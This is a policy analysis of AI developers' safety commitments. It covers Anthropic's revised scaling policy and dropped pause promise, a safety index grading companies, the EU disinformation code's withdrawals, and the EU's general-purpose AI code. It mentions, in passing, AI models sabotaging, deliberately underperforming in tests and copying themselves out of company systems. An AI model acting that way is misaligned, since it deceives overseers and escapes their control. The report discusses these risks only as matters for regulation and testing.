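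A penalty for racing can change the result. If the expected penalty is *p*, a company that races gets 4 − *p* when the other company pauses and 1 − *p* when the other company races. Pausing would get it 3 and 0 in those cases, so pausing is the better choice in both if *p* is greater than 1. If a regulator catches only one offender in four, the penalty itself has to be more than 4, which is the full payoff from racing while the other company pauses.

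The penalty also has to apply to both companies. Suppose only A would face it, perhaps because A has made a public promise and would lose its reputation by breaking it. A then pauses, B races, and the result is 0 for A and 4 for B. Anthropic says it wants to avoid this outcome. The risk of it is a reasonable argument against a strict promise by one company, and an equally good argument for a law that covers everyone. Anthropic accepts this, since it writes in the policy that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to decide whether each developer's case for safety is adequate.

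The example leaves out several considerations. A national regulator cannot easily penalise a foreign competitor, so a law that binds two American companies could leave both in A's position against a Chinese one. Detection may be poor, because much of the relevant work happens inside the companies. Real companies also deal with each other repeatedly and can reward restraint with restraint, which sometimes sustains cooperation without a penalty. A company with a long lead may lose little by pausing for a few weeks. The table also omits the public, which would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe, so an outcome that suits both companies could be terrible for everyone else.

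### Was the old promise a constraint?

The obvious objection is that a promise a company can drop when it becomes hard to keep never constrained the company. Anthropic's partial answer, given in Version 3.0, is that it had not yet reached the point where it would have to pause alone, though that situation "looks likely enough that we want to prepare for it". Anthropic therefore dropped the promise before it had to choose between keeping and breaking it. That is more honest than waiting, but it hardly makes the promise look stronger, because a promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company.

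The critics' best evidence concerns a different threshold. The old policy required Anthropic to publish an "affirmative case" on the risk from models with goals of their own once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher at the company. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and relied on more subjective judgment than the company would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold and kept only a much higher one. Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so it did not simply avoid the subject, but it no longer had to show that it had reduced that risk to an acceptable level.

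However, Anthropic built the ASL-3 safeguards because the policy required them, and applied them to a model that might not have needed them. The policy did constrain the company, but only when complying was much less of a burden than a long pause while competitors carried on.

Williams and Freund at first viewed the revision rather negatively but came to see it more favourably. They think dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A company that breaks a famous promise attracts scrutiny and perhaps regulation, and one that pauses sends a credible signal that the danger is serious. A company that instead publishes a report admitting high risk and justifying going ahead would do neither. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker promise without the new reports. But they had always doubted that Anthropic would really pause, and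 they think it better to state the limits openly than to keep the promise and use the footnote to avoid it.

They count the new documents as real gains. They think no other developer explains in a structured way why it went ahead with a model, including models it uses only internally. The existing safeguards also stayed in place. Their main reservation is that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They suggest some firmer commitments that would have been easy to make, such as minimum staffing for the roadmap's goals or a board vote before releasing models above a certain capability. They also think that a company that blames a collective problem should lobby harder for the regulation that would solve it.

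Their preference for honesty is persuasive about Anthropic's own conduct but less so about the arrangement. Outsiders cannot rely on a policy that a company may revise on its own whenever it concludes that a commitment is unrealistic.

### Four more versions and two risk reports

Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July 2026. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on July 8. Some of the changes made the policy stricter. Since April the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to demand an outside review and must approve the reviewers, and since July the company has had to disclose every redaction. The April revision also clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause in situations that the appendix does not cover, and the current text adds that Anthropic "would strongly consider" doing so. Because this statement describes Anthropic's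 state of mind, an outsider could never show that the company had broken it.

Another change reduced openness inside the company. Under version 3.0, all staff with regular clearance received the complete Risk Reports, so they could object if the public version hid something important. Under version 3.4, Anthropic need only give the complete text to 200 employees, although the rest get a version with few redactions. Anthropic says that as the company grows, some information has become too sensitive to share so widely.

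Anthropic also redefined the threshold for automated AI research twice, in April and in July. Crossing this threshold is one of the two conditions for compulsory outside review. A model now crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI appears to have doubled the pace of AI progress, so that one year brings what would normally take two. For instance, if the effective scale of AI training normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold. Under the July revision, the threshold is not crossed if progress is steady or slowing overall, even if AI has made it dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been. Anthropic argues that such a trend could well continue without accelerating, and it concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

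The new documents have already revealed some useful facts. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, breaks its argument about misaligned models into eight claims, such as that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, so that a critic can say which one fails. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, it also disclosed that classifiers against biological weapons had been switched off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, and it downgraded a verdict from the company's February report. Those classifiers are part of the ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic presents as the policy's main success. The disclosure counts in favour of the reports, since outsiders could hardly have found the gap. But it also means that a central safeguard had a large gap for almost a year while Anthropic believed the policy was working.

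Outside review has produced disagreement too. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed their early warning threshold. METR had seen a private version of the report and a large amount of other unpublished data. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, but METR could disclose that information had been redacted and whether any finding depended on it. This is a better check than the old policy provided, but METR can only publish its opinion. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether to go ahead.

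Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal that the company met early. In February it set out to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks in its weapons classifiers that was at least as good as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. It expressed only moderate confidence of succeeding by January 2027, and reported success in October 2026. Unlike much of the Seoul pledge, the goal was specific enough that the company could have clearly failed to meet it, but Anthropic itself judged whether it had succeeded.

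### Other companies' pause promises

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. The institute is a non-profit that has campaigned for years to slow AI development.

For the Index, the institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, under 37 indicators in six areas. They used public documents, news reports, test results and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies, each in the areas they knew best, and could weigh the indicators within an area as they saw fit. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area and then averaged the six results. It used the American university scale, which runs from 4 points for an A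 to 0 for an F.

| Company | Overall grade | Overall score | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B− |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C− |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | D− |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

Anthropic still ranked first in the Index for its safety framework after the revision, because the reviewers found it the most detailed and credited its provisions for outside checks. One reviewer nevertheless judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the Index recommends that Anthropic reverse it. The ranking is not entirely independent of Stelling and colleagues' grades, since the institute used indicators and evidence from their organisation, SaferAI. Like those grades, it also depends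 heavily on what companies disclose.

The Index describes the other three retreats only briefly. It reports that OpenAI's updated framework allows the company to adjust requirements based on what competitors do, that Google DeepMind has effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta has also backed away from its own. These are individual reviewers' judgments, and they do not show that the other companies were following Anthropic, whose own exception for competitors dates from October 2024. Four companies under the same pressure could easily have reached the same conclusion separately, as the two-company example would predict.

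The example also fits what the companies have said about pausing together. The Index reports that in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. Their support was conditional on several leading companies, including Chinese ones, stopping at the same time on terms that each could verify. None offered to pause first, and none specified what would trigger a pause or who would decide when it ended.

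### The delay of November 2026

On November 30, nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic announced that it had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the decision. The company was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, and may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

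The delay is evidence against the bleakest reading of the two-company example, because a leading developer slowed down without a law or a matching promise from its competitors. Investors did not seem to mind either. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose by about 7 percent when the market opened, although rumours of a breakthrough in codebreaking were also circulating. But a company near the front of the field gives up little by waiting six weeks, and Anthropic chose when to stop, for how long, and what will count as enough progress to start again.

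In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay published the same day, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) still calls a general halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. He also defends the race to the top. As part of this strategy, he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and he says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. He admits that the strategy works best for the leading company and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic therefore draws its competitors into two races, one towards safer practices and one towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He considers this a bad trade-off because he thinks even Anthropic's practices are badly inadequate.

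Amodei now wants legislation to set the pace of AI development. He proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version on its own, and the difference gives some idea of how much restraint it thinks it can exercise alone. He also wants the law to block the training or release of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. This is close to the promise Anthropic dropped in February, but it would bind every developer the law could reach. That would remove much of the competitive reason for breaking the promise, but a regulator would face the same problem Anthropic had with its own thresholds, because nobody can yet tell with confidence when a model has crossed one.

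## The EU disinformation code, from pledge to legal benchmark

Before signing the White House pledges, Google, Meta and Microsoft had all signed a voluntary EU code on disinformation that later gained legal effect. Their case therefore shows how large technology companies treat their promises once breaking them has legal consequences.

Facebook, Google and Twitter were among the first signatories in October 2018. Microsoft joined in 2019 and TikTok in 2020. They promised, among other things, to label political advertising, close fake accounts and cut off advertising money to sites that spread disinformation. The signatories' website, the Code of Conduct on Disinformation Transparency Centre, describes this first version as effective during elections and the pandemic. But the European Commission found in its September 2020 assessment that companies applied the code incompletely and differently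 from country to country, and that the code lacked shared definitions and indicators for judging their performance. In May 2021 the Commission published guidance for a stronger version.

### The 2022 code and its reports

The signatories, who by then included fact-checkers and campaign groups, agreed on the new version in June 2022. It contains 44 commitments, divided into 128 measures (Ó Fathaigh, 2024, *Latest reports under the Code of Practice on Disinformation*). Each company chooses which measures to sign up to. It must then report in writing what it has done about each one and, for many, supply figures for every country.

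Some of these figures are useful. Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* notes that the reports were the only source of numbers on how many researchers had asked platforms for data and how many had received it. Other figures reveal little. For example, LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, reported that it had restricted zero advertisements for misinformation in each of 30 countries in late 2025.

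The first reports under the new code appeared in early 2023. Nine academics reviewed them and found that 55 percent of the written answers were missing or incomplete, according to The Journal's *Major internet companies not doing enough to combat misinformation, report finds*. Mündges and Park (2024), in *But did they really?*, also concluded that the platforms had only partly complied. The Commission singled out Twitter, and EU Reporter quoted one commissioner as saying that its report "lags behind others". Twitter left the code that May, and the code gave no one the power to stop it or penalise it for leaving.

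### What legal recognition changed

The Digital Services Act is the EU's main law on online platforms. Its strictest duties fall on services that at least a tenth of the EU's population uses each month (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). These services must assess the risks they pose to matters such as elections and take reasonable steps to reduce those risks. If they fail to do so, the Commission can fine them up to 6 percent of their worldwide turnover. The Commission added ChatGPT to the list of these services in August 2026, so OpenAI now has the same duties.

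In October 2024 the signatories asked for official recognition of the disinformation code under the Act. The Commission and a board of national regulators approved the request on February 13, 2025, and recognition took effect on July 1. The European Commission's *Commission endorses the integration of the voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2025) describes the code as a benchmark for judging whether platforms comply with the Act.

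Recognition had two main consequences. First, very large platforms must now pay an independent auditor to check each year whether they have kept the commitments they signed. After a negative finding, a platform has a month to report how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations or justify doing something else.

The second concerns the consequences of a breach. Breaching the code is still not in itself illegal, but the Commission can treat it as evidence that a platform has not done enough to reduce its risks. Complying with the code helps a platform's defence but does not guarantee that it will succeed. EUbusiness reports that full adherence "may be considered" an appropriate way to reduce risk, and Digital Journal reports that an EU official told reporters that signing did not amount to a "presumption of innocence". This protection is weaker than a presumption of conformity, which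 would put the burden of proof on the authorities.

Platforms could still withdraw. The same official said of Meta that "we cannot force them to stay". Under a recital to the Act, a passage explaining its purpose, the Commission may take into account that a platform refused to join a code and did not properly explain why. Democracy Reporting International reads the Act as requiring a platform that stays out to show that its own measures work at least as well. The Commission could ask for that, but a recital alone does not create a duty.

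Companies therefore had an incentive to sign fewer measures, because auditors would check every signed measure each year, while declining one carried only a vague risk that the Commission might someday find the company's explanation inadequate.

### How much the companies withdrew

The platforms submitted new lists of measures in January 2025, shortly before the code's recognition. Democracy Reporting International, a campaign group that has signed the code, compared them with the lists from 2022.

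| Service | Measures signed in 2022 | Measures signed in January 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Advertising | 49 | 21 | −57% |
| Bing Search | 75 | 33 | −56% |
| LinkedIn | 99 | 47 | −53% |
| Google Advertising | 69 | 42 | −39% |
| TikTok | 114 | 72 | −37% |
| YouTube | 77 | 58 | −25% |
| Google Search | 70 | 55 | −21% |
| Instagram | 113 | 96 | −15% |
| Facebook | 112 | 96 | −14% |
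| WhatsApp | 33 | 30 | −9% |
| Messenger | 34 | 31 | −9% |
| **Total** | **845** | **581** | **−31%** |

Democracy Reporting International's *Analysis of CoP Commitments* (2025) earlier gave totals of 855 and 586. Most of the difference in the 2022 figure comes from Google Advertising, which that analysis credited with 23 measures on monitoring the code when only 13 exist.

The overall fall of 31 percent understates the change because many measures concern running the code, such as attending its committee or updating its website, and companies mostly kept those. On the earlier count's figures, the other measures fell by 44 percent, from 490 to 273. Measures on working with fact-checkers fell from 73 to 26, and only Facebook, Instagram and TikTok kept any.

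Google Advertising and TikTok each dropped all 24 of their measures on political advertising, on the grounds that they do not allow it. Excluding those 48 measures, the fall is still 38 percent. Their explanation is also incomplete, because a ban has to be enforced, and Democracy Reporting International found political actors getting round TikTok's ban during Romania's elections.

The companies gave little detail about the rest. Google said that the fact-checking measures were not "relevant, pertinent and practicable" and that it had other ways to help users judge accuracy, but did not list them. TikTok kept some of its fact-checking promises on condition that similar services did the same, much as Anthropic's safety framework ties some promises to what competitors do. Meta kept nearly all of its fact-checking promises but warned that it might reconsider.

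### LinkedIn before and after

LinkedIn ticked 44 items on its own checklist for the second half of 2025 (*Code of Conduct on Disinformation*, 2026), three fewer than the campaigners counted. The table shows this count alongside the campaigners' figures for 2022.

| Subject | 2022 | Second half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Placement of advertising | 13 | 4 |
| Political advertising | 4 | 2 |
| Fake accounts and other manipulation | 7 | 4 |
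| Tools and information for users | 20 | 7 |
| Support for researchers | 11 | 3 |
| Work with fact-checkers | 11 | 0 |
| The code's website | 14 | 10 |
| The code's committee | 6 | 6 |
| Monitoring and reporting | 13 | 8 |
| **Total** | **99** | **44** |

The last three rows, on running the code, account for more than half of what remains. Everything else fell from 66 measures to 20.

LinkedIn had not been keeping all 99. LinkedIn's *Report March 2025* (2025) covers the last months under the old list, when the company was still signed up to all six advertising measures in the code's first commitment. LinkedIn described one as irrelevant because it does not buy advertising for others. Another required it to give independent auditors access to check its reporting on advertising revenue and disinformation, and LinkedIn said it had undertaken no such audits. It later dropped both measures. The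 public lost nothing when LinkedIn dropped the first, but the audit measure was a real promise that it had not kept. TikTok and Microsoft Advertising dropped the audit measure too.

The fact-checking promises are a harder case, because LinkedIn had partly kept them. The European Fact-Checking Standards Network's *Fact-checking and related Risk-Mitigation Measures for Disinformation* (2024) reports that LinkedIn relied on a single organisation to cover 21 languages, and that the number of videos reviewed had fallen by more than 80 percent in a year. LinkedIn justified its withdrawal by saying that the measures were out of proportion to its risks. Yet Democracy Reporting International points out that LinkedIn's 2024 risk assessment rated the risk from election misinformation and related problems as "high" and listed external fact-checkers among its safeguards.

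LinkedIn now reports that its remaining risks in this area are "low" or "minimal". Both ratings could be right if the first describes the risk before safeguards and the second the risk after them. In that case, though, LinkedIn's low rating depended partly on a safeguard that it no longer promises to keep. LinkedIn removed 30,497 pieces of misinformation in the first half of 2024 and 11,956 a year later, but these figures do not show whether its conduct changed, because the second covers only content relevant to the Digital Services Act that LinkedIn found on its own initiative.

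### The first audits and the enforcement of 2026

Auditors had no reason to examine the disinformation code in 2025 because the period they were auditing ended before July. The code first appears in the audits for 2025–26, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that companies were still publishing those audits on December 1, 2026, so it is too early to say how many commitments the auditors found broken.

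The EU recognised a similar code on hate speech in January 2025, and auditors assessed compliance with it sooner. Of the seven very large platforms that had signed it, five included the results in their 2025 audit reports, TikTok had not yet done so, and X (formerly Twitter) did not report on individual commitments.

Audits under the rest of the Act suggest that auditors will sometimes criticise the companies that pay them, and that companies can tolerate the criticism. X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, published unfavourable findings on duties that the Commission was already investigating. X then hired a different firm, as DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) recounts. In 2026 FTI rejected Pornhub's reasons for not checking users' ages across its site. Pornhub had failed its audit on protecting minors for the second year running, and it still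 refused to introduce the checks.

The Commission's enforcement in 2026 has concentrated on subjects other than disinformation. Sarah K (2026), in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, highlights children's safety and addictive design. EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026) covers a complaint also made about AI regulation, that the enforcement teams have too few staff.

Under the Act, the Commission can turn commitments a company offers during an investigation into binding obligations. If the company then breaks one, the Commission can fine it for that alone, whereas a breach of the disinformation code is only evidence in a larger case. In early December, the Commission accepted Meta's commitments to make it easier to report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting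 illegal content*).

### Did legal force shrink the promises?

EFCSN objected in January 2025 that platforms had accepted the fact-checking measures while they were voluntary and backed out as the code gained legal strength. The timing supports this, as does one of the reasons LinkedIn gave for dropping measures on media literacy and safe design. LinkedIn considered their wording too vague and cited "auditing challenges". LinkedIn's complaint has some merit, because signing a vague promise carries little risk until an auditor must decide what the words mean.

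Neither politics nor exposure to audits fully explains the withdrawals. Politics may have played a part, since January 2025 was also the month in which Donald Trump returned to office and Meta announced that it would end fact-checking in the United States. But Meta, which had attacked the EU's rules as censorship, cut its commitments far less than Microsoft did. WhatsApp and Messenger, which were in principle outside the Act's scope, cut very little, as one would expect if companies feared auditors. Yet Microsoft Advertising, which was also not on the list of very large platforms, made the deepest cut of all.

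A more forgiving view is that companies only withdrew promises they were already breaking. EFCSN's *The Moment of Truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025) found that some platforms had ignored their commitments for years before formally abandoning them. In their reports on the second half of 2024, Google and YouTube wrote "not subscribed" beside the fact-checking measures, although they still subscribed to most of them during that period.

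This is probably true of many measures, but not all. TikTok dropped the measure on using fact-checkers' work across its service even though it had recently extended its fact-checking to four more EU countries. A broken promise also has some value, because without one fact-checkers could not have shown that Google was in breach. They can no longer make that complaint. Those who still work with platforms have little other influence. *Accountability in name only* (2026), a survey of fact-checkers in 21 EU countries, found that they had limited insight into how their work affected platforms' decisions.

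The two explanations are compatible. Poor compliance helps explain which promises companies dropped. Companies had broken some of these promises for years without consequences, and the prospect of audits helps explain why they dropped them when they did. These lists don't show how much worse disinformation became as a result. Science Feedback (2026) measured disinformation on six platforms in four countries and got consistent results in two periods, but it had no baseline from before the withdrawals.

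The Commission made withdrawal easy by letting companies choose which measures to sign up to, and letting them revise those choices just before the code became a legal benchmark. It could have required an equivalent replacement for every measure dropped, but a company might then have left the code altogether, as Twitter did. Signatories of the EU code for AI models can also leave. After leaving, Twitter, now X, was still bound by the legal duties that apply to every very large platform, whether or not it has signed a code. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaching those duties over its blue checkmarks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to its data.

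## The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The EU's code for AI models had a statute behind it from the start, whereas the disinformation code went years without one. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, imposes binding duties on developers of general-purpose models and leaves much of the detail to a code of practice. Developers helped draft the code, and most of the large ones have signed it. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers for breaching the Act's duties.

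### What signing gains a company

Article 53 of the Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to document each model, give information to the authorities and to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, whose effects could spread across the EU. Their developers must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attack. Article 55 does not specify which tests to run, how much risk is acceptable or how many days a company has to report an incident.

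The code, which the Commission published on July 10, 2025, fills in those details. Its chapters on transparency and copyright cover Article 53. The Safety and Security chapter covers Article 55, so it matters only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

Under the Act, a developer can rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance until a formal European standard exists. Following such a standard would create a presumption of conformity, but following the code does not. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states in the first objective of its safety chapter that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance".

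The Commission and a board of national representatives have confirmed that the code is an "adequate voluntary tool", according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. That is a judgment about the code as a method, which a company can still apply badly. If a developer carries out every measure and the Commission still considers its model too dangerous, the Commission can find a breach of Article 55 without first having to overturn a presumption of compliance. A signatory that misses one of the code's deadlines has not automatically broken the law, because the legal duties are in the Act.

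The safety chapter contains one real presumption of compliance, which covers only one of several dozen measures. A company is presumed to have met the measure on internal responsibilities if it sets up, among other things, a board committee for systemic risk, a separate risk executive and an internal audit function.

The practical benefits of signing the code depend on how the Commission uses its discretion. According to Bristows' *EU AI Act* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines, the Commission will trust signatories more and concentrate on whether they keep to the code, and it may count their signature in their favour when it sets a fine.

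A company that does not sign must demonstrate compliance by other adequate means. The Commission expects it to report its measures, including through a gap analysis that compares them with the code's. The company may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models. The Commission therefore compares even companies that reject the code against it. This puts more pressure on companies to sign than the disinformation code did, although the guidelines only describe how the Commission intends to act and give signatories no right to lenient treatment.

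### From the framework to the decision to release

The safety chapter builds on the safety framework, a document that most large developers already had. Each signatory must write one that defines levels of risk, called tiers, and the safeguards each tier requires. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The signatory must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of adopting the framework but, unlike a company in Braithwaite's scheme, does not need the agency's approval.

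At least once a year, the company must review whether the framework is still adequate and record any failure to follow it.

The company then assesses the risks of each model. Four are compulsory:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over the model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

The company must also search for other risks, using a list that ranges from major accidents to threats to democracy. For each risk, it develops scenarios, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The testers must be at least as good at getting dangerous work out of the model as the people who might misuse it. For cyberattacks, that means giving the model the kind of tools a capable criminal group would give it. The testers must also guard against the model deliberately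 underperforming in tests.

The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable. Its risk tiers must be measurable and based at least partly on what the model can do, and at least one must be above the model's current level. The company must leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that fail. It may develop, release or use the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must hold the model back or restrict it, add safeguards and assess it again.

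This is close to the pause promise that Anthropic dropped from its own policy in February 2026. Anthropic is still a signatory, so a version of the promise remains in a text that the company cannot revise alone. The chapter also has no clause that lets a company lower its safeguards because a competitor has been careless. But each company still decides how much risk is acceptable and has to justify the decision to the AI Office, so the strength of the promise depends on whether the AI Office can recognise a poor justification.

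### Outside evaluators, security and reports

Both the company's own staff and qualified outsiders must test a model before release. A company can skip outside testing if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It can also skip outside testing if it searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when judging the risk. This second exception is sensible while qualified evaluators are scarce, but it gives companies little reason to help increase their number.

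After release, the company must give an adequate number of independent researchers free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against researchers who follow basic rules, and normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. These requirements give researchers much of the protection that more than 350 people requested in the open letter of March 2024.

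The security rules require companies to defend, at minimum, against a group roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. Companies must also protect against insider threats, which include AI models copying themselves out of the company's systems. The minimum excludes the most capable state hackers, whom Anthropic had concluded no company could stop alone.

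All this goes into a report on the model, which the AI Office normally receives by the day of release. The company must explain why the risks are acceptable and what would make that explanation fail. It must include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, which makes it harder to present only flattering examples. It may remove information only where national security law requires this. The public sees much less, because companies have to publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. This is much less access than Ayres and Braithwaite wanted public interest groups to have.

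If something goes wrong, the deadline for a first report depends on the harm.

| Harm involving the model | Days to report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 |
| A person's death | 10 |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 |

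The period starts when the company learns, or reasonably suspects, that its model helped cause the incident. The company must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks and submit a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

### What the code took from the companies

Much of this follows the companies' own safety frameworks. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the third draft's safety measures with what leading companies already did voluntarily. The table compares the final text with company practice more briefly, using the reviews of 12 company frameworks described earlier.

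| Subject | Company practice in 2025 | What the code added |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Nine of 12 frameworks had them | Thresholds must be measurable, and one must lie above the model's current level |
| Halting deployment | Nine of 12 set conditions for it | The company must justify each decision to go ahead to the AI Office |
| Risks not yet on the list | No company had a real process for finding them | A structured search before each release |
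| Internal audit | Seven of 12 companies scored zero | Someone must give the board assurance that risk management is adequate |
| Outside evaluation | Some companies invited testers | Compulsory, with two exceptions |
| Incident reports | The White House and Seoul pledges set no deadlines | First reports within 2 to 15 days |

The first two rows come fairly directly from the companies, although the influence probably ran in both directions, since most of the 12 frameworks appeared while drafts of the code were circulating. The code went furthest beyond existing practice by giving people outside the developing team, and outside the company, a role in the process.

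The code also requires many measures to be "state of the art". Its glossary defines this as going beyond "best practice", which is whatever method developers of these models accept as the best available. A company therefore cannot defend a weak test by pointing out that its competitors use the same one. This could gradually raise standards, but developers still have a lot of influence over the baseline because it depends on what they accept.

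### Nearly 1,000 participants

Nearly 1,000 people and organisations, including developers, other businesses, academics and campaign groups, took part in the drafting between September 2024 and July 2025. Independent experts chaired the working groups and wrote the text. Yoshua Bengio, for example, chaired the group on technical ways of reducing risk. Participants commented on the drafts in writing and in working groups, and the developers also had separate workshops.

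The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) paired its commitments and measures with key performance indicators, which would have given outsiders something definite to check. The final safety chapter has no such indicators, which gives developers more flexibility but leaves the AI Office without a simple way to show that a company has fallen short. The Commission had criticised the first disinformation code for lacking this kind of indicator.

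The drafts also differed on discrimination. The second draft required every developer of an advanced model to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination, and the third moved it to a list of risks that developers could choose to consider. The final text compromises by leaving discrimination out of the four compulsory risks but requiring companies to consider it when they look for other risks. There is a respectable legal argument for not making it compulsory, since the Act defines systemic risk as specific to the most capable models, and much weaker systems can discriminate too. Leaving it out also benefited developers, who had one fewer compulsory assessment to carry out.

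In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, alleged that the developers had privileged access, mainly through their separate workshops. Most other participants had to make their case in large meetings and written comments.

The drafters responded by being open about their reasoning, and wrote in the second draft that explaining their motivations was a central priority. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) attributes its revisions to a thorough review of comments from stakeholders in general. The Act also supports the drafters' approach to the workshops, because it allows the AI Office to invite developers to help draft codes and gives civil society and academics a supporting role.

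The charge of unequal access is well founded, since the workshops were an official part of the process. It is much harder to show that they decided the outcome, because the drafters did not link each change to the comments behind it, and the final chapter kept compulsory outside evaluation, one of its most demanding requirements for developers. Access was unequal partly because regulators depended on developers' knowledge. To learn whether a test is feasible, drafters have to ask the people who run such tests, but they could have published what the developers told them.

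### Who signed and who refused

The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and many smaller European firms that the safety chapter may never affect. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must prove in some other way that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. It called the copyright provisions an overreach and considered other parts of the code harmful to innovation.

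Meta refused to sign any part of the code, and DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the Commission's list of signatories either. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The code does go into more detail than the Act. Article 55 does not mention free access for outside researchers or a limit of 30 business days on delaying their findings. But companies can propose other measures that reduce the risks equally well, and Meta remains subject to the Act without signing. A stronger complaint would be that the Commission's guidelines make the code less voluntary than it looks.

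The code requires more of some signatories than they had been willing to promise on their own. Mistral, which missed the Seoul deadline for publishing a safety framework, must now write one for any model with systemic risk. xAI's framework contains thresholds that the company "may utilize", while the code requires measurable tiers that determine whether the company can proceed with a model. The AI Office will have to determine whether these companies have changed their practice, because most of the evidence goes to it in confidence.

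### A year without penalties

The duties for new models took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

During that year, if a signatory had not yet carried out every commitment, the AI Office would assume that it was acting in good faith and help it catch up. In early 2026 the AI Office also set up a taskforce of signatories, which most of them joined. *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* (Werner, 2026) describes the taskforce's job as discussing how to apply the code and commenting on guidance. The AI Office chairs it and publishes short summaries of its meetings. The taskforce resembles the one for the disinformation code and has the same drawback, that companies help to interpret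 their own promises.

Most of the detailed work took place in "technical compliance dialogues", in which AI Office staff questioned developers about their risk assessments. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls these dialogues a "first tool of choice", and the AI Office planned to continue or intensify them after it gained its formal powers. There is a good case for starting with dialogue, since regulators had never supervised frontier models and companies may explain their difficulties more frankly when their answers won't lead directly to a fine. The dialogues are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much they achieved.

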